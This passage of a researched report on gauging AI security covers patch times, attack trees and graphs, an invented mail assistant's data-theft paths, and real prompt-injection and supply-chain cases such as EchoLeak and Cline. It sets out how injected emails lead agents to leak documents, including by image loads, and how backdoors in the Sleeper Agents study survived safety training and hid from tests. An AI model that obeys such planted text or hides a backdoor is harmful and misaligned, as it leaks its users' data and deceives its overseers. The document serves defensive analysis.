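type recidivism = reported flaws of a type already seen in the project ÷ all reported flaws.

If a company receives 20 reports covering five types of flaw, the first report of each type is new and the other 15, or 75%, are repeats. A high share of repeats suggests that developers keep repairing individual flaws without changing the design that produces them. The share is undefined when there are no reports, as with the mail assistant if nobody has looked for flaws in it.

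The measure is biased because it tends to rise as a project ages and fewer new types of flaw are left to find. For AI systems, it also depends heavily on how finely the company sorts its flaws. If "prompt injection" is one type, every prompt injection report after the first counts as a repeat. Sorting by technique would be more useful, for the same reason that listing techniques improves a prompt test.

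### Fixing a flaw in a model

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an attack on databases. A website often builds a database command that includes something a visitor typed. If the program pastes that text directly into the command, the database may carry out part of it as an instruction. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database treats the text only as data. They still forget to do this. WordPress had to fix an SQL injection flaw in July, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). But once programmers properly repair the faulty command, an attacker can't reopen the flaw by choosing different words.

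A language model has no such remedy, because nothing reliably separates its instructions from its data. Training and filters usually lower the success rate of some attack techniques without ruling out the rest. Developers can also remove the model's permission to take harmful actions. This can work very well, but it fixes the system around the model and leaves the model as easy to trick as before.

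A successful fix can be narrow, as Anthropic's response to a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 shows. Researchers at Amazon had used the jailbreak to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide an exploit. Anthropic suspended the model worldwide after the US government imposed export controls, and brought it back on July 1 with the filter described earlier. The filter blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong", according to Poireault.

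By the usual definition, Anthropic had patched the flaw only 19 days after the export controls began. But even for that one technique, if 1% of attempts got through independently of one another, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that any answers that get through wouldn't be detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, so the company still had to adjust it after release.

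Patches to ordinary software can also be incomplete and have side effects, as PHP2Shell showed. But PHP's developers could trace their flaw to particular code and reason about every input that reaches it, which nobody can yet do for a large model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions.

### Repairing a poisoned model

Poison in a document store is the easiest kind to remove. Once someone finds the false document, the company can delete it in minutes and check the fix by repeating the question that drew on it. An assistant's memory takes more care to clean, because the assistant may already have copied the poison into later notes.

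Deleting poisoned training data doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The developer has to find out which source was poisoned and which models were trained on it, then either retrain those models without it or try to remove the learned behaviour from them. Retraining is fairly cheap if the poison was in a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples, but if it was in the pre-training data, the developer has to repeat the most expensive stage of development.

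Retraining also works only if the search finds enough of the poisoned documents. Suppose an attacker plants 500 documents like those in the 250-document experiment and the developer finds half of them. The remaining 250 would probably be enough to recreate the backdoor in the retrained model. The developer would have to find 400 to leave only 100, which was too few to create a backdoor in that experiment.

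Attempts to remove a backdoor without retraining the model from scratch have had mixed results. Further training on clean data weakened one backdoor, as mentioned above, but in *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models that survived standard safety training. This included adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that the bad behaviour disappeared from tests without the trigger but anyone who knew the trigger could still produce it.

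Those researchers could tell that the repair had failed because they had chosen the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the backdoor is gone or hidden, and so has no reliable end date for measuring the patch time. If anyone can download the model, a repair also doesn't fix the copies already in use.

### Timing the fix until variants fail

Patch time for prompt injection would be more meaningful if it were measured until new variants of the reported attack also fail. Suppose an outsider reports an email that makes the mail assistant send a confidential document to a stranger. After each attempted repair, a separate team writes 300 new emails with the same aim and can revise them after seeing how the assistant responds.

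| Day | Repair | Reported email | New variants that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A filter learns to recognise the reported email | Fails | 120 of 300 |
| 12 | The company trains the filter on many similar emails | Fails | 30 of 300 |
| 25 | The mail program requires an employee's approval for every message to an outside address | Fails | 0 of 300 |

The patch time as usually measured would be 2 days, but the time until variants of the attack fail would be 25 days. Zero successes in 300 tries would rule out a success rate above about 1%, but only for attacks like those tested. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, since a newer model can be easier to fool. If variants keep succeeding, the flaw should stay listed as open in the report. Otherwise, the new measure will leave out the worst cases, as the old one did.

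A company should also record how long it took to contain the problem, which can be much shorter than the time to fix it. Website owners contained PHP2Shell by taking their sites offline, and Wordfence released firewall protection for the WordPress flaws on the day they became public. On day 0, the invented company could have stopped its assistant from writing to outside addresses, then spent the next 25 days on a repair that let staff use the feature again.

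These two times would need the same scrutiny as the figures they replace. They would be good evidence of resistance only if companies with shorter times suffered fewer successful attacks. A company could also make its time look shorter by choosing easy variants.

### Patch time as a sign of readiness

The best argument for using ordinary patch times as a measure is that they show how quickly an organisation can make security changes in general. A company that needs three months to update a web server will probably also be slow to withdraw a permission from an AI assistant, because both changes require somebody to find the system, decide who is responsible and alter it without breaking other things. The insurance and incident studies discussed earlier give this some support, since patching was among the practices with the best evidence.

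The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that security chiefs ask a company for the fastest security-driven change it has made to a live system in the past year, with "a real example, not a policy statement". A real example is harder to fake than a target. But the fastest change is the company's best performance and may have taken unusual effort, such as weekend work, so it is weak evidence of how the company handles the tenth urgent flaw in a month.

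Installing updates quickly can also let an attacker in. A company that installed every update within an hour would have had an excellent patch time in March, but it could have installed the poisoned versions of LiteLLM during the roughly three hours they were available. Waiting a day would have avoided them, but the same delay would have been dangerous in October, when attackers began trying PHP2Shell on a large scale soon after the fix appeared. Because a single target can't suit both cases, the company needs to be able to install an urgent fix within hours and hold back a routine update until somebody has checked it.

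For the mail assistant, a drill would be more informative than the six-day median. The security chief could tell staff, without warning, that a stranger's email has made the assistant leak a document, then time how long they take to cut off its outgoing mail.

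## How does attack-path analysis assess an AI system?

The drill described above, in which staff race to cut off the assistant's outgoing mail, only makes sense if somebody has already worked out that stolen documents would leave by mail. Attack-path analysis is a systematic way to work this out. It traces the steps from an attacker's way in to the damage. Security engineers developed it for ordinary computer systems, and most of it applies to AI systems with little change.

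### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the idea with a safe. The thief's goal, an open safe, is at the top of the tree. Below it are four ways to achieve it: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, and installing it badly so that it opens easily later. Every goal or step in the tree is a node. An attacker needs only one of the branches below an OR node, such as the open safe, but needs all of the branches below an AND node. Overhearing the combination is an AND node, because the thief has to listen in on the owner and get the owner to say it.

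The analyst gives each of the lowest nodes a value, such as "possible" or a cost, and works upwards. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's example of opening a safe, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to somebody who knows the combination. If better pay raises the price of that bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because threatening the person is now cheaper than bribing them.

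Strengthening one step helps only until another becomes easier to attack. Judging by Schneier's attack tree for PGP, an email encryption program, longer encryption keys would make almost no difference, because an attacker could much more easily record what the victim types. Similarly, if a model resists 99.99% of attacks typed into a chat window but attackers can also reach it by email, strengthening the chat defenses further may make little difference.

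The values also depend on the attacker. Schneier notes that bored graduate students rarely use bribery or blackmail, while organised criminals may be willing to pay for expensive attacks and risk prison.

### Attack graphs and cuts

In a network, one break-in often leads to several others, which is awkward to draw as a tree. In a 2002 paper, Oleg Sheyner and colleagues presented a program that draws attack graphs instead (reprinted in Longstaff and Wing, 2004, *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*). Each node in these graphs is a state of the network, such as "the intruder controls the first server but not the second". Each arrow is an attack step that changes the state. An attack path is a chain of arrows from the starting state to a state in which the intruder has reached the goal.

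Their example has two servers behind a firewall, four kinds of attack step, and an intruder who wants full control of the database server. A cut is a set of steps whose removal breaks every known path to the goal. Three of the four kinds are cuts on their own, so preventing any one of them stops the intruder. Preventing the fourth, which exploits a flaw in a login service, leaves a path open, but the intruder can no longer use it without setting off an alarm.

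A cut is minimal if putting back any of its steps would reopen a path, but a minimal cut isn't always the smallest one. Suppose one path needs steps *a* and *b*, and another needs *a* and *c*. Removing *b* and *c* is a minimal cut, but removing *a* alone also blocks both paths. The 2002 paper proves that finding the smallest cut is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large graph. Finding a minimal cut is easy, and if a system has only a handful of paths, an analyst can find the smallest cut by hand.

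The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each calculated assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. The researchers used this to compare two places for a new sensor. They arbitrarily set a sensor's chance of detection at 80% for an attack on the login service, 50% for the planting of a false trust setting, 95% for a login that uses this setting, and 20% for the last step on the database server. At first, the intruder's best plan was to take over the first server through the login service and attack the second from there, because nobody monitored traffic between the two. The chance of doing this undetected was 20%.

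| New sensor | Intruder's best route | Chance of staying unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Through the first server | 0.2 |
| On the database server | Through the first server | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| Between the two servers | Directly to the database server | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 |

With the sensor between the servers, the old route would have only a 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005 chance, so the intruder has a better chance attacking the database server directly. Either placement adds one to the tool count, but the intruder is more than six times as likely to stay unnoticed when the sensor is on the database server.

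### Building graphs from facts and rules

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) made the method practical for large networks. MulVAL combines facts, such as "the web server has this flaw" or "the internet can reach the web server", with general rules. Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if they can reach a program there that has a suitable flaw. MulVAL then uses each conclusion as a fact in other rules, until the rules produce no new conclusions.

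MulVAL assumes that an attacker never loses access to one thing by gaining access to another, so it doesn't have to check every possible order of steps. It analysed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in about 16 seconds. The 2002 program took two hours to draw the graph for a network of a few machines.

Ou and colleagues also tried MulVAL on a real network with about 700 users. A scan found four flaws on the workstations, but only one gave an outsider a path to the users' files. Exploiting the other three required an account on those machines, and the administrators trusted everyone who had one. They patched the flaw that outsiders could exploit and left the others, because fixing those would have meant restarting machines that people were using. The patch removed every known path from the internet, even though three of the four flaws remained. This result holds only if trusted people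 alone use those accounts, because an outsider with a stolen password could exploit the remaining flaws.

The program can also add hypothetical flaws to the facts and check whether the network would withstand them. This test suits AI systems well because nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore an attacker's instructions. The analyst can assume that the model will follow them and see how much damage would result.

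### Mapping the mail assistant

To map an AI system, the analyst lists what outsiders can write to, what the model reads, what it can do, what data it can reach and how data can leave. For the invented mail assistant, the lists might look like this.

| What to list | The mail assistant |
|---|---|
| Places outsiders can write to | Staff inboxes; the document store, because the company files incoming mail there |
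| What the model reads | Employees' requests; incoming mail; documents that its searches return |
| What it can do | Search the store; send mail; answer in a chat window |
| Data it can reach | Every document in the store, including the customer list |
| Ways out | Mail to outside addresses; the chat window, which loads images from outside addresses |

The list of ways data can get out is the easiest to leave incomplete. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls these routes "almost limitless", because a tool can leak data by requesting a web address, loading an image or showing a link for the user to click. The list of actions needs more detail than a list of accounts. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

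An analyst can look for steps missing from an attack path by going through MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of tactics and techniques used against AI systems, and checking whether each technique would work on the system being assessed. The catalogue itself doesn't show whether a technique would work, because it doesn't specify which model versions are vulnerable or how an attack proceeds (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025, *ATAG*).

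Next, the analyst joins the lists by drawing an arrow wherever the result of one step makes another possible. This gives at least three paths:

1. A stranger's email reaches the assistant. The model follows an instruction in it, searches the store for the customer list and mails the list to the stranger.
2. The attack starts in the same way, but the data leaves when the chat window loads an image from the stranger's address.
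3. A stranger's email gives false bank details for a supplier, and the company files it in the store. Weeks later an employee asks for the supplier's details, the assistant finds the false ones and repeats them, and the employee pays the stranger.

The table shows which paths remain if the company removes one step.

| Step removed | Path 1: theft by mail | Path 2: theft by image | Path 3: false bank details |
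|---|---|---|---|
| Reading incoming mail directly | Open | Open | Open |
| Filing outside mail in the store | Open | Open | Closed |
| Searching the store | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Sending mail to outside addresses | Closed | Open | Open |
| Loading outside images | Open | Closed | Open |

The first two paths stay open even when the assistant no longer reads incoming mail, because the same email still goes into the store and the model reads it when a search returns it. To keep outsiders' text away from the model, the company would have to stop the assistant from reading incoming mail directly and also stop filing that mail in the store.

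The smallest cut is to remove the document search, which closes all three paths but also removes much of the reason for having the assistant. The company might prefer to block mail to outside addresses, block outside images and stop filing outside mail in the store, which is a larger cut but a less disruptive one. The smallest cut is therefore the best only if all steps are equally disruptive to remove.

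Some cuts can't be enforced in practice. Paths 1 and 2 would both close if the model never followed a stranger's instructions, but no available training or filter ensures that. Matsuoka makes the same point about a hidden compromise that spreads among AI agents: "not every mathematical cut is equally enforceable". Removing any one of six conditions would break all the paths in his model. One is the agent's permission to act, which a reliable authorisation check outside the model could remove for every path. If the company can't guarantee the removal of any of the six, it has to block the routes of spread in sets of two or three.

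### Where an attack success rate belongs

An attack success rate from an injection test estimates the probability of one step, that the model follows the attacker's instruction. Let *s* be this rate and *r* the probability that all the other steps on the path succeed. One hostile email then succeeds with probability *sr*, and the earlier formula for repeated attempts becomes

1 − (1 − *sr*)^*n*.

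Suppose that *s* is 0.2% for path 1, that the other steps always succeed (so *r* = 1), and that 1,000 hostile emails arrive. These numbers and the effects of the defences in the table are invented.

| Defence | Chance per email | Chance of at least one theft by mail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 86.5% |
| A better model that halves the success rate | 0.1% | 63.2% |
| An employee must approve outside mail, but approves 30% of the malicious messages | 0.06% | 45.1% |
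| A detector that independently catches 90% of attacks | 0.02% | 18.1% |
| The mail program blocks all mail to outside addresses | 0 | 0 |

Halving the attack success rate against the model halves the expected number of thefts, from two to one, but reduces the chance of at least one theft by only about a quarter. Getting that chance below 5% would require cutting the success rate to about 0.005%, a fortyfold reduction. Blocking outside mail reduces the chance of theft to zero, even if the model follows every hostile instruction it reads.

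That zero applies only to path 1. Data could still leave through an image, and path 3 doesn't require data to leave, because a poisoned document misleads an employee who then makes the payment. An injection test doesn't give the success rate for path 3. The company would have to measure that separately with planted documents, as Korn did.

The percentages also depend heavily on the assumptions behind them:

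- **Independent emails.** Suppose the 1,000 emails are really 10 attacks, each sent 100 times, and that an attack either always works or never does. With a 0.2% chance that any given attack works, the chance of a theft is 2%, not 86.5%.
- **An independent detector.** If the detector catches 90% of hostile emails overall but only half of those that would fool the model, the chance of a theft is 63.2% instead of 18.1%.
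- **A rate that applies to real attackers.** If the 0.2% comes from a fixed prompt set and an adaptive attacker succeeds 2% of the time, a theft is practically certain without the detector and 86.5% likely with it.
- **The number of emails.** With 100 hostile emails instead of 1,000, the chance of a theft would be 18.1% without any detector.

Blocking outside mail depends on the mail program enforcing the rule correctly, not on any of these assumptions. Testers can check that enforcement much more thoroughly than they can check a model's response to every possible email.

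### Rules and designs that limit an injected model

For data theft, the five lists can be reduced to a check for three things, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attack tree would put these under an AND node, so removing any one of them cuts the attack path. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of the cases, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. They can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources, because those users may add a new route themselves.

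Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to attacks in which no data leaves. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Making a payment is one example of changing state. In Meta's example, a mail assistant could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, by working without real private data, or by sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties in one session shouldn't operate without supervision. An agent can sometimes switch between permitted combinations. For example, it could browse the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate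 before it opens internal systems.

The rule doesn't block path 3. A mail assistant that reads strangers' mail and private documents but can't send anything has only two of the properties, but it can still give an employee false bank details. Meta says the rule doesn't cover "lower consequence" results of injection such as misinformation in an answer, but a wrong answer can be costly if somebody acts on it. Meta also warns that people may approve actions without checking them, so the approval step in the table above lowers the risk of theft but doesn't remove it.

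Developers can also enforce such limits in software while leaving the agent most of its abilities. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system called CaMeL that does this. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted content but can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks each action against a policy before carrying it out.

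Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to send a supplier the contract mentioned in the supplier's last email. Under CaMeL, text in that email could affect which contract the assistant picks, but it couldn't add a step that searches for the customer list. If the email gave a different address for the reply, the policy could still block the assistant from sending the contract there.

In AgentDojo's simulated offices and banks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantees hold however an attacker words an email, as long as the policies are right and the interpreter has no flaws. They don't cover attacks that only change the text shown to the user, such as by slanting a summary, so CaMeL would not close path 3 by itself.

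*RATION* (2026) proposes a more flexible control, which weighs the estimated risk of an agent's action when deciding whether to allow it. This could preserve more of an agent's usefulness than a fixed ban. But a control that allows some risk is no longer a cut, and its value again depends on how accurate the risk estimates are.

### Attack graphs for AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have written programs that draw attack graphs for AI agents. Gandhi and colleagues built one called ATAG, which extends MulVAL with facts such as which agents take outside input, which pass messages to each other and which model each one runs on.

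The researchers tried ATAG on an automatic mail responder made up of five agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. One agent coordinates the others, which fetch, sort, prioritise and answer emails. The researchers attacked the system with two emails. The first got it to reveal some of its instructions in a reply. The researchers used those instructions to write the second, which led the answering agent to search the mailbox for confidential messages and send extracts to the attacker. ATAG's graph for this system shows five intermediate steps before the leak. Because the researchers had written rules to describe these attacks, the graph shows that ATAG can represent them, but not that it would have discovered them.

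ATAG uses published success rates as values for single steps. The researchers' database had 44 records covering 37 model versions. One record gives a 64% success rate for an attack that uses a poisoned document store to extract data from a system running on a small Llama 3 model. ATAG scores a path by multiplying the values of its steps. Where several steps lead to the same intermediate goal, it keeps only the highest score. That is reasonable for ranking paths, but it can understate the total risk. If two independent routes each work 10% of the time, an attacker who tries both succeeds 19% of the time.

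ATAG's rules also treat a guardrail as either missing or present. Its rule for prompt injection allows the step only if the agent has no input sanitisation. Adding an input filter therefore deletes the step from the graph, even if the filter misses half of all attacks. This is also the main mistake in measuring tool coverage. An analyst can avoid it by keeping the step and lowering its probability by the share of attacks that would otherwise succeed but are stopped by the filter.

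*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses trees that show attacks and defences together, and combines standard severity scores along whole attack paths. The method is meant to work with partial knowledge of a system, so that designers can compare defences before building it.

*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) derives its graphs from an agent program's source code. In one example, only the research agent can search the web and only the operations agent can send email. The research agent can hand a task to the operations agent, so text from a webpage could influence an outgoing email, although a person has to approve every email. A list of the two agents and their tools would not show this path.

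Existing inventory tools can miss the connections between components. On a sample of 100 projects, one such tool listed 3,615 components but no connections, while AgentFlow listed 2,295 components and 1,008 connections.

Wang and colleagues then ran AgentFlow on 5,399 agent programs from the code-sharing site GitHub. It reported risky paths from untrusted input to a powerful tool in 238 of them, or 4.4%. In 129 of those programs the tool could send data out, and in 41 it could run commands or code. The researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the path was real but AgentFlow had overestimated the harm the tool could do, for example when the tool could only read a database.

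The 4.4% could still be too low. Wang and colleagues also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risk, and found 9 risks that AgentFlow had missed. With a sample of that size, the true share could be from about 4% to 16%. If such agents are common, the missed risks could outnumber the reported ones.

A path in the code also doesn't prove that an attack would work. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents. An attacker controls only the content that the agent processes, and the agent itself writes the command that starts the skill. A connection between outside input and dangerous code is therefore necessary for an attack on the skill's code, but not sufficient. Checking only the skill's code would also miss an attack that takes effect when the agent's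 computer interprets the command, before the skill starts.

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) explains that an operation's name is not enough to judge its danger, because the name doesn't show whether an agent can influence the operation, whether the operation crosses a trust boundary or what protects it. For example, two assistants may both have a "send mail" function, but one may be able to write to anybody and the other only to colleagues.

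### What connected tools expose

Many AI systems use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other programs. Programs that offer these tools are called MCP servers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers and found 1,062 that could take in outside text, read private data or send data out. These tools were on 370 of the servers (27.2%).

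Only two servers had all three abilities. An auditor who checked the servers one at a time would therefore find almost no complete path for data theft. But a user who connects a web reader, a file reader and a mail tool creates such a path, even if all three tools work as intended. In the attack that Zhao and colleagues describe, the attacker places instructions where the victim's assistant will read them during an ordinary task. The attacker doesn't need to break into any server or know which files the victim has.

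Rapid7, a security company, reached a similar conclusion from its own survey of MCP servers, though its account gives no figures. Most servers posed little risk individually, and the danger came from combining them. The rarest ability it found was running arbitrary code. These surveys describe what tools could do if somebody connected them, but they don't show how many people use a dangerous combination.

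The set of available tools also changes quickly. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (2026) searched for MCP servers that anyone on the internet could reach and confirmed about 640. It tested 414 of them and reported tool poisoning, in which a tool manipulates how an agent behaves, on 47. Between two searches three days apart, the number of servers it could confirm fell from 464 to 296, and 193 of the earlier servers disappeared from the results.

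A company therefore has to redraw its map whenever somebody connects a new tool. Suppose the invented company has blocked mail to outside addresses and the loading of outside images, and an employee then gives the assistant a tool that opens webpages. Strangers can now also put text on webpages for the assistant to read, and the assistant could send out the customer list by including it in a web address it requests.

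## Does attack-path analysis predict real compromises better than the counts?

Nobody has attacked the invented mail assistant, so its attack paths can't show whether attack-path analysis predicts compromises. A measure of security predicts compromises if it differed beforehand between the systems that attackers later compromised and similar systems that stayed safe. Jailbreak rates would pass this test if assistants with high rates later suffered more thefts than assistants with low rates. Attack-path analysis would pass if attackers mostly got in where an analyst had drawn a path and mostly failed where the analyst had found none.

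Insurers' claims records allow such comparisons for ordinary security controls, but hardly any such data exists for AI systems. The AI Incident Database (2026), for example, has an entry on an attack on the coding agent Cline, but a list of incidents leaves out similar agents that nobody broke into. Such lists also contain mistakes. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), over 50 companies planted recommendations in assistants' memories, but Microsoft had found about 50 prompts from 31 companies.

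### Five documented cases

In January 2025 the firm Aim Security found that a stranger could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by sending a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. The entry point was an employee's inbox. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could read the stranger's email along with any files and messages the employee had access to, and confidential details could leak through an image that loaded automatically. The attack got past an injection detector, a filter for outside links and a rule about where images could come from. It was a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May and published it in June.

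Matsuoka describes a similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent connected to a user's Gmail. The attack again began with an email, and the agent could read the inbox and send data out through the web. Because the data left from OpenAI's servers, the victim's company might not have detected the theft through its own monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and Matsuoka found no sign of victims.

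In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports that users post on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the agent could run commands. The agent had few permissions, but it shared temporary storage with the process that publishes new versions of Cline, and an attacker could use that storage to reach the publishing credentials, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026). On February 17, 2026, somebody used one of these credentials to publish an altered version that installed a second AI agent on users' machines without their consent. That version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The second agent was a legitimate program, so the damage was small, but the attacker could have published something much worse.

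In another real attack, in March 2026, attackers reached LiteLLM through the Trivy scanner and used it to steal credentials. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the index that distributes Python packages, reports over 119,000 downloads of the poisoned versions in the two and a half hours before they were quarantined. The number of victims was probably lower, because one machine can download a package many times.

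In the poisoning case, ordinary businesses made real attempts to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. The entry point was a link that a user clicked, the prompt could reach the assistant's memory, and the intended damage was slanted advice. Microsoft found the prompts in links that passed through email over 60 days, but didn't measure how many attempts succeeded. False posts by activists did have a visible effect, once leading DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that President Trump had died of rabies, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Examples of poisoned training data still come mainly from research. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

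The table shows what each measure could have told somebody before the event.

| Case | Jailbreak rate | Tool count | Patch time | Path diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Nothing, since the user was the victim | Several safeguards in place, three of which failed | Nothing, since customers had no patch to install | An assistant that reads strangers' email and private files and loads images |
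| ShadowLeak | Nothing, for the same reason | The customer's own tools, none of them on OpenAI's servers | Nothing, for the same reason | An agent with access to both an inbox and the web |
| Cline | Nothing about commands hidden in problem reports | Nothing about the shared storage | A serious report still open, if the company counted open reports | Strangers' text reaching an agent that runs commands |
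| LiteLLM | Nothing | One more tool, which was the way in | A good score for users who updated fastest and so ran the greatest risk | A scanner running close to publishing credentials |
| Planted recommendations | Nothing | Nothing, unless a tool checked the memory | Nothing | A link that can write to memory, and later advice that draws on it |

The jailbreak column is a little unfair because a test of indirect injection would have been more relevant. Such a test might still have been falsely reassuring. Cline's sorting agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which had one of the lowest injection rates of any model at the time, but the security researcher Adnan Khan needed only one attack that worked in this setting. In *Clinejection* (2026), he reports that his injection worked in every attempt on a copy of Cline's repository, though he doesn't give the number of attempts.

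### Paths drawn after the event

Every compromise follows some chain of steps, so anyone who knows how it happened can draw its path. The last column of the table was therefore bound to look good. The invented mail assistant's second path, theft by image, closely resembles EchoLeak, but it isn't a prediction, because the map was drawn for this example more than a year after EchoLeak became public.

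A fair test also has to count the paths that nobody used. Suppose that 2% of AI assistants suffer a serious compromise in a year, and that analysts had found a path to serious damage in 95% of those. If they also find one in 90% of the assistants that stay safe, then an assistant with a path on its diagram has a

0.02 × 0.95 / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.90) = 2.1%

chance of compromise, which is hardly more than the 2% for assistants in general. If they find a path in only 10% of the safe ones, the chance is 16%. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, but a rough diagram will show a path in almost any assistant that reads outside mail and private files.

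The cases that become public are also a biased sample. Researchers found EchoLeak and ShadowLeak by looking for ways to steal data by email, so it isn't surprising that both fit a path diagram. According to Trend Micro, the LiteLLM attack was discovered because a bug in the malware crashed a machine. Without that bug, the thieves might have gone on stealing credentials unnoticed. The bias can also work against the counts. If a detector or a quick patch stops an attack, there is usually no incident to report, so published cases make tools and patches look less useful than they are.

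There may soon be more real cases to study. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injection.

### Paths described before the event

Cline is the best case for attack-path analysis because Khan reported the attack path to the company on January 1, 47 days before the altered version appeared. He had traced the path from a stranger's problem report to the publishing credentials. Earlier research by the firm Aikido Security had described the same kind of misconfiguration in general terms.

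Khan published his attack path on February 9, after the company had failed to respond. Publishing a path can help bring about the attack it predicts, but the intruder had probably already got in. Khan found signs of tampering in the publishing process from January 31 to February 3, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) lists a suspicious account that opened and closed test reports on January 31. Khan couldn't confirm that the intruder came in through the sorting agent, though he considers it the most obvious route.

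Cline removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes of Khan's publication but 39 days after his report, so its patch time would have looked excellent or terrible depending on which date the measurement started from. The company also tried to replace its credentials on February 9, but its staff deleted the wrong one. The management page they checked showed no active credentials, although the stolen one still worked. A dashboard would have shown the flaw as fixed eight days before the attack. A careful count of open reports, however, would have given the company a warning throughout January.

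The mistake also created a small natural experiment. Khan's path led to three places where Cline publishes its software. Cline had successfully replaced the credentials for two of them, and the altered version appeared only in the third, where the old credential still worked. On February 10 an anonymous person had told Khan that they held valid credentials for the third and for one of the other two. If that was true, replacing the credential for that other place probably prevented a second altered version, but three places and one intruder are too few to prove it.

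*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) searched for attack paths on a larger scale, examining 13,392 automated workflows that use AI agents, as Cline's did. It reported 519 possible injection flaws and confirmed that the kind of attacker it assumed could exploit 496 of them, 343 of which were previously unknown. An exploitable path isn't yet a compromise, and most of these projects may never be attacked. But because the list existed before any attacks on them, researchers could later check whether attackers had compromised the flagged projects more often than the others.

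*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attack scenarios on five live workflows from four AI providers. The most serious weaknesses arose because the workflows loaded settings from an outsider's contribution before anyone had accepted it, and gave those settings the same authority as the operator's instructions. Two of the attacks also worked on two other platforms, GitLab and Hugging Face. A model's resistance to injection offers little protection here because the system presents the attacker's text as trusted. A path diagram would show the problem if the analyst knew when the workflow loads its settings.

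### Attack graphs against two red teams

Researchers have compared predicted attack paths with what attackers managed to do on ordinary computer networks. *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) tested MulVAL, the attack-graph program described above, on networks built for eight fictitious organisations, with 199 target machines. MulVAL used the layout of the networks and a commercial scanner's list of flaws to classify each machine by whether an outsider could take full control of it. Two teams of security specialists from Swedish defence organisations then attacked the networks for 48 hours, using only publicly available tools.

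| MulVAL's prediction | Attackers took full control | Attackers did not | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 29% |

The attackers compromised a larger share of the machines that MulVAL had classified as impossible to compromise than of the other machines. Using these predictions to decide which machines to protect would have worked worse than picking machines at random.

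Much of this result comes from a single flaw that the scanner missed and the attackers used on 24 machines. Those machines were presumably all among the 34 that MulVAL got wrong. Without those 24, the shares are 8% and 11%, so the predictions would have been useless instead of backwards. The scanner had also missed the flaws that attackers used on the other ten machines MulVAL got wrong.

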